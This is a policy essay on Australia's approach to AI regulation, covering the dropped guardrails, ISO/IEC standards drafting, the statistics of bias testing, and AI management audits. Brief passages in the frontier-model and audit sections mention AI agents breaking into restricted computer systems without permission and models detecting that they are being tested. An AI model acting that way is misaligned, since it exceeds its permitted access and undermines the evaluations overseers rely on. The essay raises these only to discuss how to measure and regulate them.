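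The European Union's AI Act and a Canadian bill instead listed high-risk uses. A company can check a list to see whether its use is high-risk, but the list can include harmless uses and miss new ones. General principles avoid both problems, but they let each company judge its own case, and it has an obvious interest in deciding that its tool is not high-risk. A Senate committee later recommended combining principles with a list of examples that the government could extend. That seems the better design, since the retailer could look up hiring tools and the law would still cover uses that nobody had thought of.

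The second way to count as high-risk was to be a general-purpose model, one that people can use or adapt for a variety of purposes. The department reasoned that nobody can foresee everything such a model might do, and that by the time a harm becomes foreseeable, it may be too late to prevent it. The department was less clear about which models it meant. It first limited the category to "advanced, highly-capable" models, but later proposed to apply the guardrails to all general-purpose models. The broader definition would include even a small free model that can summarise emails and translate menus. The department also asked whether to use a threshold based on computing power, such as 10^25 or 10^26 calculations during training.

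Nine of the mandatory guardrails matched the voluntary ones. Guardrail 10 would have required organisations to "undertake conformity assessments", formal checks that they complied with the other guardrails, instead of engaging with stakeholders. The retailer would have had to pass such an assessment, with its file as evidence. The department still called engagement with affected people critical, but no longer gave it its own guardrail. This made the list easier to enforce, because a regulator can check whether a company completed an assessment much more easily than whether it listened to stakeholders.

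The department offered three ways to put the guardrails into law:

- **Domain-specific:** amend existing laws one at a time, so that the rules for medical devices, for instance, would include the guardrails.
- **Framework:** pass one Act that sets out the guardrails, and amend existing laws to fit it.
- **Whole-of-economy:** pass a new AI Act that applies across every sector.

The first option would have helped the retailer's applicants only if Parliament had also amended a law that covers hiring. A general Act would have covered them from the start, though it would have overlapped somewhat with existing rules in sectors that already have strict safety requirements. The framework option would have given every sector the same definitions but still relied on existing regulators to find the staff and expertise.

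Consultation on the proposal ran from 5 September to 4 October 2024. *Taking responsibility* (Ornelas, Gordon and Mellis, 2024) reports that the government had published 275 submissions by 17 October. Supporters included an industry body, the Australian Information Industry Association (AIIA, 2024), which had taken part in the expert group that advised on the proposal and wanted the guardrails in place before the next election.

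The government dropped the proposal after that election. Henry Fraser, a legal scholar at Queensland University of Technology, writes that the industry minister Ed Husic had driven it and that it "evaporated" when Tim Ayres replaced him in May 2025. The National AI Plan of December 2025 relied on existing law, and Fraser says the government abandoned the guardrails "with almost no explanation".

### The dispute over a general AI law

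In November 2024, the majority of the Senate's Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence recommended the third option, a new law for high-risk uses across the whole economy. Science and Technology Australia, which represents scientists and technologists, also supported it. The committee members from the conservative Coalition disagreed, and the government eventually sided with them.

The government argues mainly that existing law already covers most of what could go wrong with AI. An employer who discriminates breaks the same law whether a manager or software rejects the applicant. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources describes Australia's legal frameworks as "largely technology-neutral" and cites a Treasury review that found consumers have the same protections for AI products as for traditional ones. On this view, a general AI Act would mostly repeat duties that businesses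 already have.

In 2024, however, the same Department of Industry, Science and Resources had concluded that the regulatory system was "not fit for purpose" for the distinct risks of AI. It accepted that laws on privacy, discrimination and consumer protection apply to AI, but people could not always use them. Many laws assume that a human made the decision, and victims may have no way to prove what happened. To win a discrimination case, a rejected applicant would probably need to know that a tool had ranked the applications and had ranked similar people lower. Only the retailer and its supplier would have that information. In *Introducing Mandatory Guardrails for AI in High-risk Settings* (2024), the Law Council of Australia, the national body for lawyers, called the department's paper thoughtfully prepared and noted its premise that current law may not adequately remedy some of the harms.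 Fraser complains that the government never acknowledged the contradiction between its two positions, and this is the most serious weakness in the government's case. Either the 2024 finding was wrong, and the government should explain why, or the gaps are still there.

In an interim report in August 2025, the Productivity Commission, the government's independent economic adviser, recommended pausing the mandatory guardrails until the government had finished reviewing existing laws for gaps. It also recommended treating AI-specific rules as a last resort. The Commission accepted that the law might have gaps and disputed only how to fill them. Parliament could, for example, give people a right to an explanation of automated decisions without passing a general AI Act.

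But these smaller reforms have also been slow. Fraser points out that the government committed to consulting on a second round of privacy reform in 2024 and that it was still pending in July 2026. In July 2023, a royal commission recommended rules for automated decisions in government. The safety chapter of the National AI Plan sets no deadline for closing the gaps, so people could wait years while the government decides whether it has reached the last resort.

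Opponents of a general law also worry about its economic cost. The commission estimated that AI could add more than $116 billion to the economy over a decade, and it feared that badly designed rules would limit this gain. The Coalition senators had similar concerns about jobs and productivity. In 2024, the department argued instead that low public trust was slowing the adoption of AI and that guardrails would help. It also planned to leave low-risk uses alone, which would have spared most businesses, though covering every general-purpose model would have reduced that benefit. The department was still asking how to ease the burden on small firms. It also wanted rules that matched those of the EU and Canada, but this trade argument weakened when the Canadian bill lapsed in January 2025.

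Finally, AI changes so quickly that a detailed Act might be out of date within a few years, whereas regulators can adapt how they apply existing laws. The department replied that waiting is risky too, because AI can spread harm quickly and a remedy may arrive after the problem has changed. Its guardrails were also broad enough to last, since a duty to test a system before using it makes sense for any system. This is a good reply for the guardrails, but not for a threshold based on computing power.

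The case for a few specific duties looks stronger than the case for a general Act. The applicants need the retailer to test the tool, tell them about it and keep records that someone else can inspect. Parliament could put those duties in employment law or in an AI Act, and the choice would make little difference to the applicants.

### The government's alternative

The government answered the Senate committee on 1 April 2026, about 16 months after the final report. It responded to the recommendations in themed groups rather than accepting or rejecting each one (Australian Government, 2026). In its response to the group on safety and regulation, which includes the recommendation for a general law, the government says established laws will "remain the foundation". That amounts to a refusal, though the response does not mention the mandatory guardrails by name. The government also points to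 the AI Safety Institute, which has $29.8 million over four years. Fraser thinks this is far too little for the range of work the government expects from the institute.

On 20 July 2026, five days after Albanese announced the Australian Standards for AI, six ministers set out five further areas of work in the Australian Government's *AI Consumer safety priorities*. The first is a digital duty of care, which would make AI companies design for safety and deal with potential harm in advance. The law firm Gadens contrasts this with the Online Safety Act, which relies on complaints from users. Of the five, the duty of care comes closest to the preventive duties that were dropped with the guardrails, and Fraser calls it a "possible bright spot" because a general duty could apply in many situations. The government had already committed to it in late 2024. It would probably cover a chatbot that gave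 dangerous advice to a teenager. Whether it would cover the supplier of a hiring tool, let alone the retailer, depends on the drafting.

The second is privacy reform. Gadens expects tighter rules on consent and on how organisations collect and use personal information, as well as a privacy code for children. It also lists a right to sue over serious invasions of privacy, but that right has existed since 10 June 2025. The most useful reform for people looking for work would be a right to ask for meaningful information about how a largely automated decision was made, which a 2022 review of the Privacy Act proposed. In April, the government said it was considering this as part of its work on government services. If the right were limited to those services, it would help someone who was refused a pension but not someone who was refused a job. A new duty that starts on 10 December requires privacy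 policies to disclose only the kinds of decisions that are automated, so the retailer won't have to explain any particular rejection.

The third priority, safety at work, belongs to a forum where the government, employers and unions discuss AI. The forum could agree on rules for software that monitors staff or ranks applicants, but as a consultative body it cannot impose them.

Under the fourth, the government is examining whether consumer law deals adequately with surveillance pricing, in which a shop uses personal data to guess how much each customer will pay, and with AI agents that buy things on people's behalf. Fraser finds it hard to reconcile this with the Treasury review, which had found consumer law basically fit for AI only nine months earlier. The two do not quite contradict each other, since a law can suit most products and still fail to cover a new way of setting prices. But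 changes to consumer law would do little for job applicants, who are not buying anything from the retailer.

The fifth is a framework for automated decisions within federal agencies. It responds to Robodebt, which used automated calculations to unlawfully claim debts from people on welfare. The framework should help people who deal with the government, but it wouldn't cover private employers. Unless the duty of care or the workplace forum leads to rules on hiring, the retailer could still buy its tool, skip the tests and wait to see whether anyone complained.

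## How standards bodies turn principles into testable requirements

A retailer that wants to test its hiring tool for bias has to decide what result would count as a pass, because the government's guidance leaves acceptance criteria to each organisation. A technical standard could set those criteria for everyone. The first premise of the case for standards is that people can write requirements that capture what safe deployment takes. Standards committees have shown that they can specify how to test an AI system, but they find it much harder to specify how much harm is acceptable, and often leave that decision to the organisation doing the testing.

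### How an AI standard is made

The international AI standards that Australia adopts come mainly from the committee ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42. ISO dates it to 2017 and lists the American National Standards Institute as its secretariat. According to Standards Australia (2025), the committee had published 39 standards by October 2025 and was developing 45 more. A catalogue page, iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42*, puts the published total at 45. Standards Australia's AI committee, IT-043, is a "mirror committee" whose members study SC 42's drafts and work out an Australian position on them.

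Under the procedural rules of ISO/IEC (2026), a proposal for a new standard needs the support of two-thirds of the participating countries that vote. In larger committees, at least five of those countries must also supply experts. The experts write a working draft. The national bodies then comment on a committee draft, usually for eight weeks, and the experts revise it until the committee's chair decides there is consensus. The national bodies then have 12 weeks to vote on an "enquiry draft". It passes if at least two-thirds of the participating countries' votes are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against.

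A standards committee can reach consensus even if some members still disagree. The chair checks that there is no "sustained opposition" from any important part of the interests concerned, and the committee's leaders judge which interests are important. Opponents have a right to be heard and can appeal, but they have no veto.

This process can take more than two years. Work on ISO/IEC 42105, *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), began on 21 August 2023. A committee draft went to members on 20 December 2024 (ISO/IEC, 2024), and a vote ran from 24 November 2025 to 16 February 2026 (ISO/IEC, 2025). When the vote closed, the project was almost 30 months old and still unfinished. In the same period, the Australian government proposed its mandatory guardrails and dropped them. A document on bias took slightly longer, from February 2022 to October 2024, according to the dates given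 for it (ISO/IEC, 2024). A project lapses automatically if it has not reached the approval stage after 36 months, although the committee can ask for up to 12 more.

Ministers defend standards largely on grounds of speed, and these figures weaken that argument. But committees can move faster by publishing a Technical Specification while they are still working towards agreement on a full standard, or a Publicly Available Specification when the market has an urgent need.

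Australian adoption adds a further delay of varying length. The international edition of ISO/IEC's *AI system impact assessment* (2025) came out in late May 2025, and Standards Australia's *AS ISO/IEC 42005:2025* (2025) followed less than four months later, on 19 September. Adopting the basic vocabulary of AI took longer. The international text dates from 2022, and Standards Australia's *AS ISO/IEC 22989:2023* (2023) appeared in August 2023. Both Australian standards are identical to the international texts, so Australians who want different wording have to get it into the international draft. If Australia wanted its own limit on bias in hiring tools, it would have to put that limit in a separate document or a law.

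### Who sits at the table

Critics suspect that large companies have too much influence over this process. *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (2025) discusses a concern from 2021 that European AI standards may serve large companies better than citizens and small businesses. The European committee can adopt SC 42's documents directly, so any imbalance of influence in SC 42 could affect Europe as well as Australia.

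Participation could become unbalanced because writing a standard takes years of meetings. A large software company can make attending them part of somebody's job, while a charity for people with disabilities may struggle to spare anyone. Amazon Web Services and Microsoft were among the sponsors when SC 42 met in Sydney in October 2025, with more than 180 experts expected. Sponsorship does not give a company votes, but it does show which organisations can afford to get involved.

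In Australia, the employers' association Ai Group has over 260 nominees on about 400 Standards Australia committees. Ai Group responds to suspicions of industry control by saying that the committees also include regulators, academics, unions and consumers, and that seats belong to nominating organisations to keep representation broad. Standards Australia's *How to Participate* gives a total of more than 5,000 experts from over 1,200 such organisations, which would make Ai Group's share about one in twenty, though other businesses nominate people too. IT-043 also draws members from outside software companies. They have included Kobi Leins, an expert in AI and international law whom Standards Australia (2024) interviewed, and the Australian Computer Society's *Standards Australia Representatives* lists a data scientist who represents that professional body.

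Consumers International and the European Trade Union Confederation are liaison organisations of the international committee SC 42. They can nominate experts to drafting groups and propose new standards, and the committee has to treat their comments like those of a country, but they cannot vote. Experts whom a country appoints to a drafting group formally act in a personal capacity. This is a sensible rule, although their employers still pay their salaries.

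The formal rules on participation are fairly open. Cost is a stronger ground for complaint, because a right to nominate an expert is worth little to an organisation that cannot pay for one to attend. Industry's presence is also useful, because people who build AI systems know how those systems fail and which tests are practical. It becomes a problem mainly when a committee has to decide how much risk other people should bear.

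### Shall, should and may

The drafting rules in ISO/IEC (2021) give a few words fixed meanings in all ISO and IEC documents. "Shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation and "may" a permission. "Must" marks a constraint from outside the document, such as a law of nature, although most people would take it for the strongest of these words. An organisation that claims to conform has to meet every requirement that applies to it but can ignore the recommendations.

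ISO/IEC's *Treatment of unwanted bias in classification and regression machine learning tasks* (2024), or TS 12791, is SC 42's main document on bias. Under its final draft, an organisation "shall" test a system on data separate from the training data, but only "should" consider a list of measures that includes meaningful human oversight. A company could therefore conform without considering human oversight.

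A Technical Specification like TS 12791 can contain requirements, but a Technical Report cannot contain requirements or even recommendations. A supplier therefore cannot conform to a Technical Report, although a buyer who sees "ISO/IEC" on the cover may assume otherwise.

Drafters may include only requirements that can be objectively verified. ISO and IEC ban phrases such as "sufficiently strong" because two inspectors could test the same object and disagree. They also prefer requirements about performance to requirements about design. A standard for tables should specify the load a table has to bear and let the manufacturer decide whether it has four wooden legs. By the same rule, a limit on a hiring tool's errors would be better than a requirement to hold a workshop on bias. There are exceptions for products such as pressure vessels, where inspectors also need to examine the manufacturing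 process.

Getting from a principle to something an inspector can use takes several steps, which the table applies to an invented standard for hiring tools.

| Step | Example |
|---|---|
| Principle | Fairness |
| Objective | Qualified people in two groups have a similar chance of reaching the shortlist |
| Requirement | The gap between the groups' true-positive rates shall be at most 5 percentage points |
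| Measure | True-positive rate: the share of qualified applicants whom the tool shortlists |
| Threshold | 5 percentage points |
| Test method | Rules on who counts as qualified, how many applicants to test and how to allow for chance |
| Evidence | A report with the data, the results and the name of whoever ran the test |

The table shows how fairness, a principle that almost everyone supports, becomes a report that a stranger could check. But the requirement does not cover some kinds of unfairness, such as when a person never sees the job advertisement because of their age, or when the tool shortlists a qualified applicant and a manager then rejects them because of their accent.

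### What the existing documents supply

SC 42 and other bodies have written parts of this sequence for several subjects. None of the documents below sets a general pass mark for a system such as a hiring tool.

| Subject | Document | Main contribution | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | ISO/IEC TR 24027 | Types of bias, and measures for them | Published 2021 |
| Bias | ISO/IEC TS 12791 | Requirements for setting criteria, testing and keeping records | Published October 2024 |
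| Robustness | ISO/IEC 24029-2 | Test methods for neural networks | Published 2023 |
| Transparency | ISO/IEC TS 6254 | Objectives and approaches for explaining AI systems | Published September 2025 |
| Transparency | IEEE 7001 | Levels of transparency that a tester can measure | 2021 edition |
| Human oversight | ISO/IEC 42105 | Guidance on control and monitoring | Draft; vote closed February 2026 |
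| Testing in general | ISO/IEC TS 42119-3 | Guidance on checking AI systems | Final draft in 2026 |

The standards on bias form the most complete set. The contents list from Standards Australia shows that AS ISO/IEC 42001, the management system standard, includes fairness among the objectives in an annex. TR 24027 describes ways to measure bias. TS 12791 requires an organisation to set its tolerances before it evaluates the system, justify them in writing and make them testable. Criteria for the system's outputs must be numerical. The organisation then compares results between groups, explains why it chose its metrics, and informs the relevant stakeholders if the system is more accurate for some groups than for others.

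This would restore some of the detail that the Australian guidance lost in 2025, but the organisation would still choose the size of the tolerance. A retailer could decide that a gap of 20 points was acceptable, explain why in writing, and claim to conform. The tolerances have to be "appropriate", but that wording looks a lot like the "adequate strength" that the drafting rules forbid, and an auditor who thought 20 points was far too many would have no figure to cite.

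Those ISO/IEC rules also let drafters allow a supplier to state its own figures when a product is too complex for them to specify its performance fully, but not for health and safety requirements. A tolerance that the user chooses may be defensible for a tool that recommends films, but much less so for one that decides which patients a hospital sees first.

*A five-layer framework for AI governance* (2025) describes standards as a source of measurable criteria for fairness and transparency. Standards do provide measures, but an organisation can measure a fairness gap precisely without anyone having decided whether it is too big. *Achieving Socio-Economic Parity through the Lens of EU AI Act* (2025) suggests that criteria based on fairness metrics could help assessors judge the risk of discrimination. They probably could, but only after someone has chosen the metric and set the acceptable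 limit.

Robustness means that a system keeps working when its inputs change in ways that should not matter. A hiring tool should not lower an applicant's score because their CV uses a different font. ISO/IEC 24029-2 covers formal methods, which use mathematical proof to show that a neural network's output stays within bounds for every input in a defined range. A proof is stronger evidence than any number of spot checks, but someone must define the range, which is easier for small changes in a photograph than for all the ways a person might describe five years of warehouse work. In their draft guidance on verification, ISO/IEC (2026) also cover simulation and other forms of evaluation, which help with systems too complex for proof.

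SC 42's work on transparency includes a Technical Specification on explainability, which Connected Automated Driving's *Standards List* dates to September 2025. IEEE, an engineering association that also publishes standards, went further by defining levels of transparency that a tester can check. But these levels mainly show what an organisation disclosed and to whom. A rejected applicant may get a full explanation of the scoring formula and still not know what to change in their next application.

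### The test decides who passes

Suppose Parliament or a committee adopted the invented requirement, and the retailer tested its tool on 400 qualified applicants from each of two groups. If the tool shortlisted 82% of one group and 78% of the other, the gap would be 4 points and the tool would seem to pass.

The result depends partly on luck, however. With a different 400 applicants in each group, the tool might have shortlisted 80% of both. Statisticians express this uncertainty as a confidence interval, a range of values for the true gap that are reasonably consistent with the result. Its width comes from the standard error:

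√(0.82 × 0.18 / 400 + 0.78 × 0.22 / 400) ≈ 0.028, or 2.8 points

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, about 5.5 points, either side of the measured gap, so it runs from about −1.5 to 9.5 points. The tool may slightly favour the group that did worse in the test, or its true gap may be almost twice the limit.

The requirement limits the gap to 5 points but does not specify how to treat this uncertainty. If the test clause uses only the measured gap, the tool passes. If the retailer has to show that the gap is unlikely to exceed 5 points, the top of the interval must be 5 or less, and the tool fails. If a regulator has to show that the gap does exceed 5 points, the bottom of the interval must be above 5 for the tool to fail, and the tool passes easily.

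A test based only on the measured gap is simple, but a tool with a true gap of 8 points would pass it about one time in seven. A supplier that ran the test five times on fresh applicants would have a better than even chance of passing at least once, so the standard would also have to require suppliers to report every attempt.

If the burden of proof is on the regulator, a retailer that wanted to pass would test as few people as the standard allowed, because a smaller test is harder to fail. The tool would fail only if the measured gap were above roughly 10.5 points with 400 people per group, or more than 20 points with 50 per group.

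Putting the burden on the retailer protects applicants best, but it requires a lot of data. At rates of 82% and 78%, the retailer would need about 12,300 qualified applicants per group to bring the top of the interval down to 5 points. If half of its 5,000 applicants a year were qualified and split equally between the two groups, collecting that many would take almost ten years. Even then, a tool with a true gap of exactly 4 points would pass only about half the time, because the measured gap would often be slightly higher.

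The supplier could combine data from many employers to get a larger sample. But this would test how the tool works on average, and ISO/IEC point out that bias can change when an organisation uses a system on a different population. Another option would be to accept an upper limit of 10 points for small employers and 5 for large ones. The retailer would then pass with its 9.5, but its applicants would have less protection because they had applied to a smaller business.

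Fairness is even harder to test for smaller groups. With 20 qualified applicants in each group, the interval would extend about 25 points either side of the result. A retailer with so few blind applicants could say almost nothing about whether its tool was fair to them, though they may have more reason than most to worry about unfairness.

The calculation also assumes that the retailer knows which applicants are qualified. It can see how the people it hired performed, but not how those it rejected would have. It could ask recruiters to judge a sample of applications without seeing the tool's scores. But recruiters who distrust gaps in a CV will mark some capable parents as unqualified, and a tool with the same bias will get an excellent result. TS 12791 warns organisations not to assume that labels made by people are high quality. A standard for hiring tools would need detailed rules on labelling,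 which could affect the result more than the choice between a 5-point and a 6-point limit.

### Two kinds of fairness that conflict

A larger sample would not solve the next problem. Suppose 50% of applicants in group A are qualified but only 30% in group B, perhaps because fewer people in group B had access to training. In both groups, the tool shortlists 80% of qualified applicants and, by mistake, 20% of unqualified ones.

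| For every 1,000 applicants | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified | 500 | 300 |
| Qualified and shortlisted | 400 | 240 |
| Unqualified and shortlisted | 100 | 140 |
| Total shortlisted | 500 | 380 |
| Share of the shortlist that is qualified | 80% | 63% |

The last row shows the tool's precision. The tool is perfect by one standard of fairness, since a person's group doesn't affect their chance of being shortlisted if they are qualified, or if they are unqualified. Yet one in five people shortlisted from group A is unqualified, compared with more than one in three from group B. A manager who interviews them may start to distrust candidates from group B, including the 240 qualified ones.

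The cause is arithmetic. If *b* is the share of applicants who are qualified, TPR the true-positive rate and FPR the false-positive rate (the share of unqualified applicants whom the tool shortlists), then:

precision = (*b* × TPR) / (*b* × TPR + (1 − *b*) × FPR)

If TPR and FPR are the same for both groups but *b* differs, precision must also differ, however the tool is engineered, unless it never shortlists an unqualified person or never shortlists a qualified one.

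The retailer could equalise precision by being stricter with group B. If the tool still shortlisted 240 qualified people from that group but only 60 unqualified ones, precision would be 80% for both groups. An unqualified applicant would then have a 20% chance of an interview in group A and less than 9% in group B. That lost chance matters because some of these "unqualified" people are only just short of qualified and might have impressed a manager in person.

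The invented requirement would allow this because it limits only the gap in true-positive rates. By choosing that measure, its drafters would have protected qualified applicants and let the retailer decide how to treat everyone else. They could have chosen equal precision, which serves managers, or equal shortlisting rates, which might appeal to someone who thinks unequal access to training is itself the injustice. Each measure favours different people, and statistical expertise cannot settle who most deserves to be favoured.

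A standards committee can make this choice itself or delegate it. In TS 12791, SC 42 delegated it to the organisation, which must give reasons for its choice. The organisation must also declare who took part in the decision, and those people must indicate whether they are satisfied with how the system operates. Recording the choice makes it easier to criticise, but rejected applicants may never see the reasons.

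### Meaningful human oversight

A false-positive rate is a number, but "meaningful" oversight is harder to define. Its absence is easier to recognise, as when a tired recruiter clicks "approve" on whatever the computer suggests. TS 12791 calls this tendency to favour a machine's suggestions "automation bias".

The easiest requirement to write is that a trained person shall review every rejection. An inspector could verify this from training records and computer logs. But if the retailer's tool rejects 4,800 people a year, a recruiter could spend 40 hours reviewing them at 30 seconds each or 400 hours at five minutes each, and either would satisfy the requirement. A minimum time per application would also be easy to check, but the recruiter could leave the file open without reading it.

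A better approach, based on the performance principle, is to test whether the reviewers catch mistakes. The retailer could mix 100 wrongly rejected applications into the normal workload, and the standard could require reviewers to overturn at least 80 of those rejections. The standard would also need to limit how often they overturned correct rejections, because a reviewer who reversed every decision would otherwise score 100%. The planted cases would have to look ordinary, or reviewers would spot them and try harder than usual. Because of chance, a score of 80 out of 100 has a 95% interval of about 72% to 88%.

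Standards bodies can therefore turn part of the idea into a testable requirement, at least when a system makes many similar decisions and somebody can establish the right answer. This would be much harder for an AI agent that does a different task each time, where a person may have seconds to notice a problem and no chance to practise. The approach also fails where reasonable people disagree. If two experienced social workers would make different decisions about the same family, a reviewer who accepts the computer's suggestion has not necessarily missed an error.

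Standards bodies differ in how much they have tried to require. ISO/IEC 42105 will offer guidance, according to its draft scope. The human oversight part of the *AI trustworthiness framework*, from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, contains both guidance and requirements. Both texts are still drafts, and the British version of the European one, BSI's *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework*, is dated 30 July 2026. Australia could wait for either text, but a regulator would find it hard to enforce one that contained only guidance.

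### Serious risks from frontier models

The proposed Australian duty to identify and manage serious risks from frontier models is the hardest test of the premise. The Medicare incident suggests one possible requirement, that a model shall not enter a restricted computer system without permission. An evaluator could give the model many tasks on the internet, or on a copy of the internet, and count how often it breaks into a restricted system.

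If an evaluator saw no break-ins in 1,000 tasks, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000 at the usual 95% confidence level. A developer whose agents carried out a million tasks a day might then have up to 3,000 break-ins a day. To show that the rate was below one in a million, the evaluator would need about three million tasks without a break-in, and those tasks would have to resemble what customers ask for. Customers keep finding new uses, and some of them want the model to misbehave, so no fixed list of tasks would stay representative for long.

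Evaluators cannot measure some risks, such as a model helping someone start an epidemic, by waiting to see how often they happen. They can test whether the model gives useful answers to dangerous questions, but they then have to estimate how much those answers would help a real attacker. Setting an acceptable threshold is also difficult. A one-in-a-million annual chance of killing a million people means one expected death a year, which is fewer than many ordinary products cause, but many people would still find that risk unacceptable.

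The ISO/IEC drafting rules say that a document may not specify a product's reliability unless a known test can verify it reasonably quickly. A manufacturer's guarantee is not a substitute for that test. Under this rule, "the model shall not cause a catastrophe" cannot be a requirement.

Drafters can write requirements for the developer. A standard could require a developer to record which test results would stop a model's release, then run a listed set of tests, and not release the model if any of those results occurs. An inspector could check each step. This resembles the exception for pressure vessels, where an inspector cannot learn everything necessary from the finished product. These requirements would make recklessness easier to detect, but they could not guarantee that a model was safe, and they would be weak if each developer chose which results would stop a release.

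They would also go out of date quickly. The normal consultation and voting periods for an international standard total 32 weeks, not counting drafting time. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reports a proposal by Kristina Fort that national AI safety institutes should advise their countries' standards bodies and also develop standards themselves. Fort expects the institutes' expertise to make them faster than the ISO/IEC committee, though people may see them as less legitimate. In Australia, the AI Safety Institute could write the list of tests and revise it every few months. The institute has the technical knowledge, but its officials have no more authority than IT-043's members to decide how large a risk of disaster Australians should accept.

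### Who should choose

*Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* objects that fundamental rights and ethics appear only in technical reports, which contain no requirements. It gives two reasons. ISO and IEC keep legal compliance out of their documents to avoid creating barriers to trade, and many people doubt that standards bodies have democratic legitimacy.

The objection goes slightly too far, since TS 12791 contains dozens of requirements about bias. But those requirements still support it, because SC 42 required tests and records without specifying how much inequality was too much.

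The voting rules also suit technical disputes better than moral ones. A vote against an enquiry draft counts only if the country submits technical comments with it. If Australia's only objection to a 5-point limit was that a committee should not set it, Standards Australia would also have to raise a technical objection for its vote to count.

Standards bodies can argue that their documents are voluntary, and that if Parliament makes one compulsory, voters can hold elected politicians responsible for that decision. This is correct in principle, but politicians may not notice that a clause on confidence intervals determines whether job applicants or employers bear the risk of a mistake.

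The procedures of standards bodies give their decisions some legitimacy. Countries vote, outsiders can comment on drafts and committees have to answer every comment, which is more than a company does when it sets its own tolerance. The technical work also has no obvious alternative home, because few members of Parliament could write a labelling protocol for job applications. These are reasonable grounds for trusting a committee's test methods, but somebody else must first weigh one group's interests against another's, because the committee doesn't have the authority to do so.

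It would therefore be best to divide the work between elected officials and IT-043, but the government has not yet said whether it plans to. For a hiring tool, Parliament or a minister could choose the measure, set the limit at 5 points and require the employer to prove compliance. IT-043 could then determine how many applications to test and how recruiters should label them.

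## What audits, certificates and model evaluations can show

Even if Parliament limited the bias of hiring tools to 5 points and IT-043 wrote a good test, someone would have to check that the retailer had run the test properly. The second premise of the case for standards is that such checks work. For a hiring tool they can work fairly well, if the assessor examines the tool and not only the retailer's procedures. They are much less reliable for the most advanced models, because developers keep some of the evidence secret and a model may detect that it is being tested.

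### Who checks, and what they look at

In a self-assessment, the retailer's own staff compare the tool with the requirements. This costs little and the staff know the tool, but they may be reluctant to tell the head of recruitment that an expensive new purchase discriminates. In a customer assessment, the retailer, as the buyer, would study the supplier's test results before signing a contract. Buyers need bargaining power to get those results. A big bank can refuse to buy until it sees them, but a supplier can ignore a business that wants ten licences. An independent assessment comes from a body that neither sells nor uses the tool, although the seller or the user usually pays for it.

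Assessors also do different kinds of work, which support different claims.

| Activity | What happens | What a good result would support |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | A laboratory measures something by a set method | This version of the tool had a 4-point gap on this sample |
| Inspection | An expert examines a particular item and judges it against requirements | Recruiters at this retailer can overturn the tool's rankings |
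| Audit | An auditor compares an organisation's records and habits with requirements | The retailer tests its tools in the way its procedures require |
| Certification | An independent body states in writing that a standard is met | The retailer's management of AI meets ISO/IEC 42001 |
| Accreditation | An authority assesses a certifier or laboratory | The certifier is competent to audit the management of AI |

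Only testing and inspection necessarily involve the AI tool itself. An accreditor may never see the tool, and publicity about accreditation can obscure this. JASANZ's *Celebrating out first AI Management System Accreditation* announced that Intertek SAI Global had become the first certifier accredited under its new AI scheme, and called this "a clear benchmark for ethical, transparent, and well-managed AI systems". JASANZ had assessed Intertek's ability to audit management systems, not whether any AI system was ethical.

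### How an audit against ISO/IEC 42001 works

ISO/IEC 42001 puts its main requirements in seven clauses, numbered 4 to 10. An organisation has to:

- decide which of its activities the management system covers (clause 4)
- adopt an AI policy and give people responsibilities (clause 5)
- plan how to assess and treat risks, including effects on individuals and society (clause 6)
- provide competent staff and keep documents (clause 7)
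- carry out the assessments and treatments it planned (clause 8)
- monitor the results, audit itself and have senior managers review the system (clause 9)
- correct failures and keep improving (clause 10)

An annex adds 38 controls, or specific measures for reducing risk, in nine areas: policies, internal organisation, resources, impact assessment, the life cycle of AI systems, data, information for affected people, responsible use, and relations with suppliers and customers. One control is to define and document how the organisation will verify that a system works.

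Organisations do not have to apply all 38 controls. They compare the annex with the risks they have found and write a "statement of applicability", which lists the controls they need and gives reasons for including or excluding each one. A retailer that buys its hiring tool could probably exclude some controls on designing AI systems, but it would struggle to justify excluding those on impact assessment. An auditor could challenge its reasons. The statement is one of the most useful documents for a customer to request, because two companies with the same certificate may have chosen quite different controls.

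Certifiers follow ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems, which splits the first audit into two stages. In the first, the auditor reviews the main documents and judges whether the organisation is ready. In the second, the auditor checks what people actually do. At the retailer, the auditor might pick the hiring tool from the AI register, ask for its impact assessment, test report and signed authorisation, and then ask a recruiter to show how to overturn a ranking. If the recruiter didn't know how, the auditor would have found a problem that a review of the written procedures could miss.

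Auditors have time to check only a sample of the records. If the retailer had 60 AI systems and six of them lacked a proper impact assessment, an auditor who picked eight at random would miss all six about 41% of the time. If the hiring tool were the only system without an assessment, the chance of missing it would be 87%. Competent auditors improve these odds by deliberately choosing risky systems, but they rely on the retailer's own register to know which systems exist, so they could easily miss the payroll system that had been scoring applicants without anyone noticing.

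The retailer would have to fix any major failures and have an acceptable plan for fixing minor ones before it got a certificate. The certifier then returns at least once a year for a surveillance audit, which is usually shorter, and does a full recertification every three years. That schedule is reasonable for a retailer that changes its tool every few years, but a frontier developer may release several models between visits.

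General audit experience is not enough for auditing AI. An experienced factory auditor, for example, may not be able to tell whether a test set overlaps with the training data. To help address this, ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO/IEC, 2025) supplements the general standard for certifiers with requirements for those that audit AI management. It aims to support their competence and consistency, and accreditors can use it as their criteria.

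India's accreditor, NABCB, checks certifiers against ISO/IEC 42006. In the form in its *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), the certifier fills in one column of a checklist that includes the standard's requirements, and NABCB's assessors complete the rest. Accreditors normally watch some real audits as well. Even so, the accreditor checks the certifier, the certifier checks the company, and the company checks its AI, so a mistake about the AI could go unnoticed at each step.

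### Certifiers and laboratories in Australia

Intertek (2025) dates its JASANZ accreditation to July 2025. By September 2026, A Good Certification Group, an Australian-owned certifier, was one of "just four" bodies with this accreditation, according to techpartner.news' *A Good Certification Group becomes accredited body for AI management standard* (2026). The article says four "globally", but this can only mean four accredited by JASANZ, since other countries have their own accreditors.

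There seems to be no published total of certified organisations in Australia. One of the new certifier's first clients was Revio, a company that advises others on cyber security and AI risk. Its founder, John Baird, said it did not want to ask clients to do something it had not done itself. That is a good reason, but a firm that sells advice on AI risk also has an obvious reason to want a certificate. Revio's example does not show whether a supermarket or a recruitment agency would go to the same trouble, or whether certification changes what organisations do.

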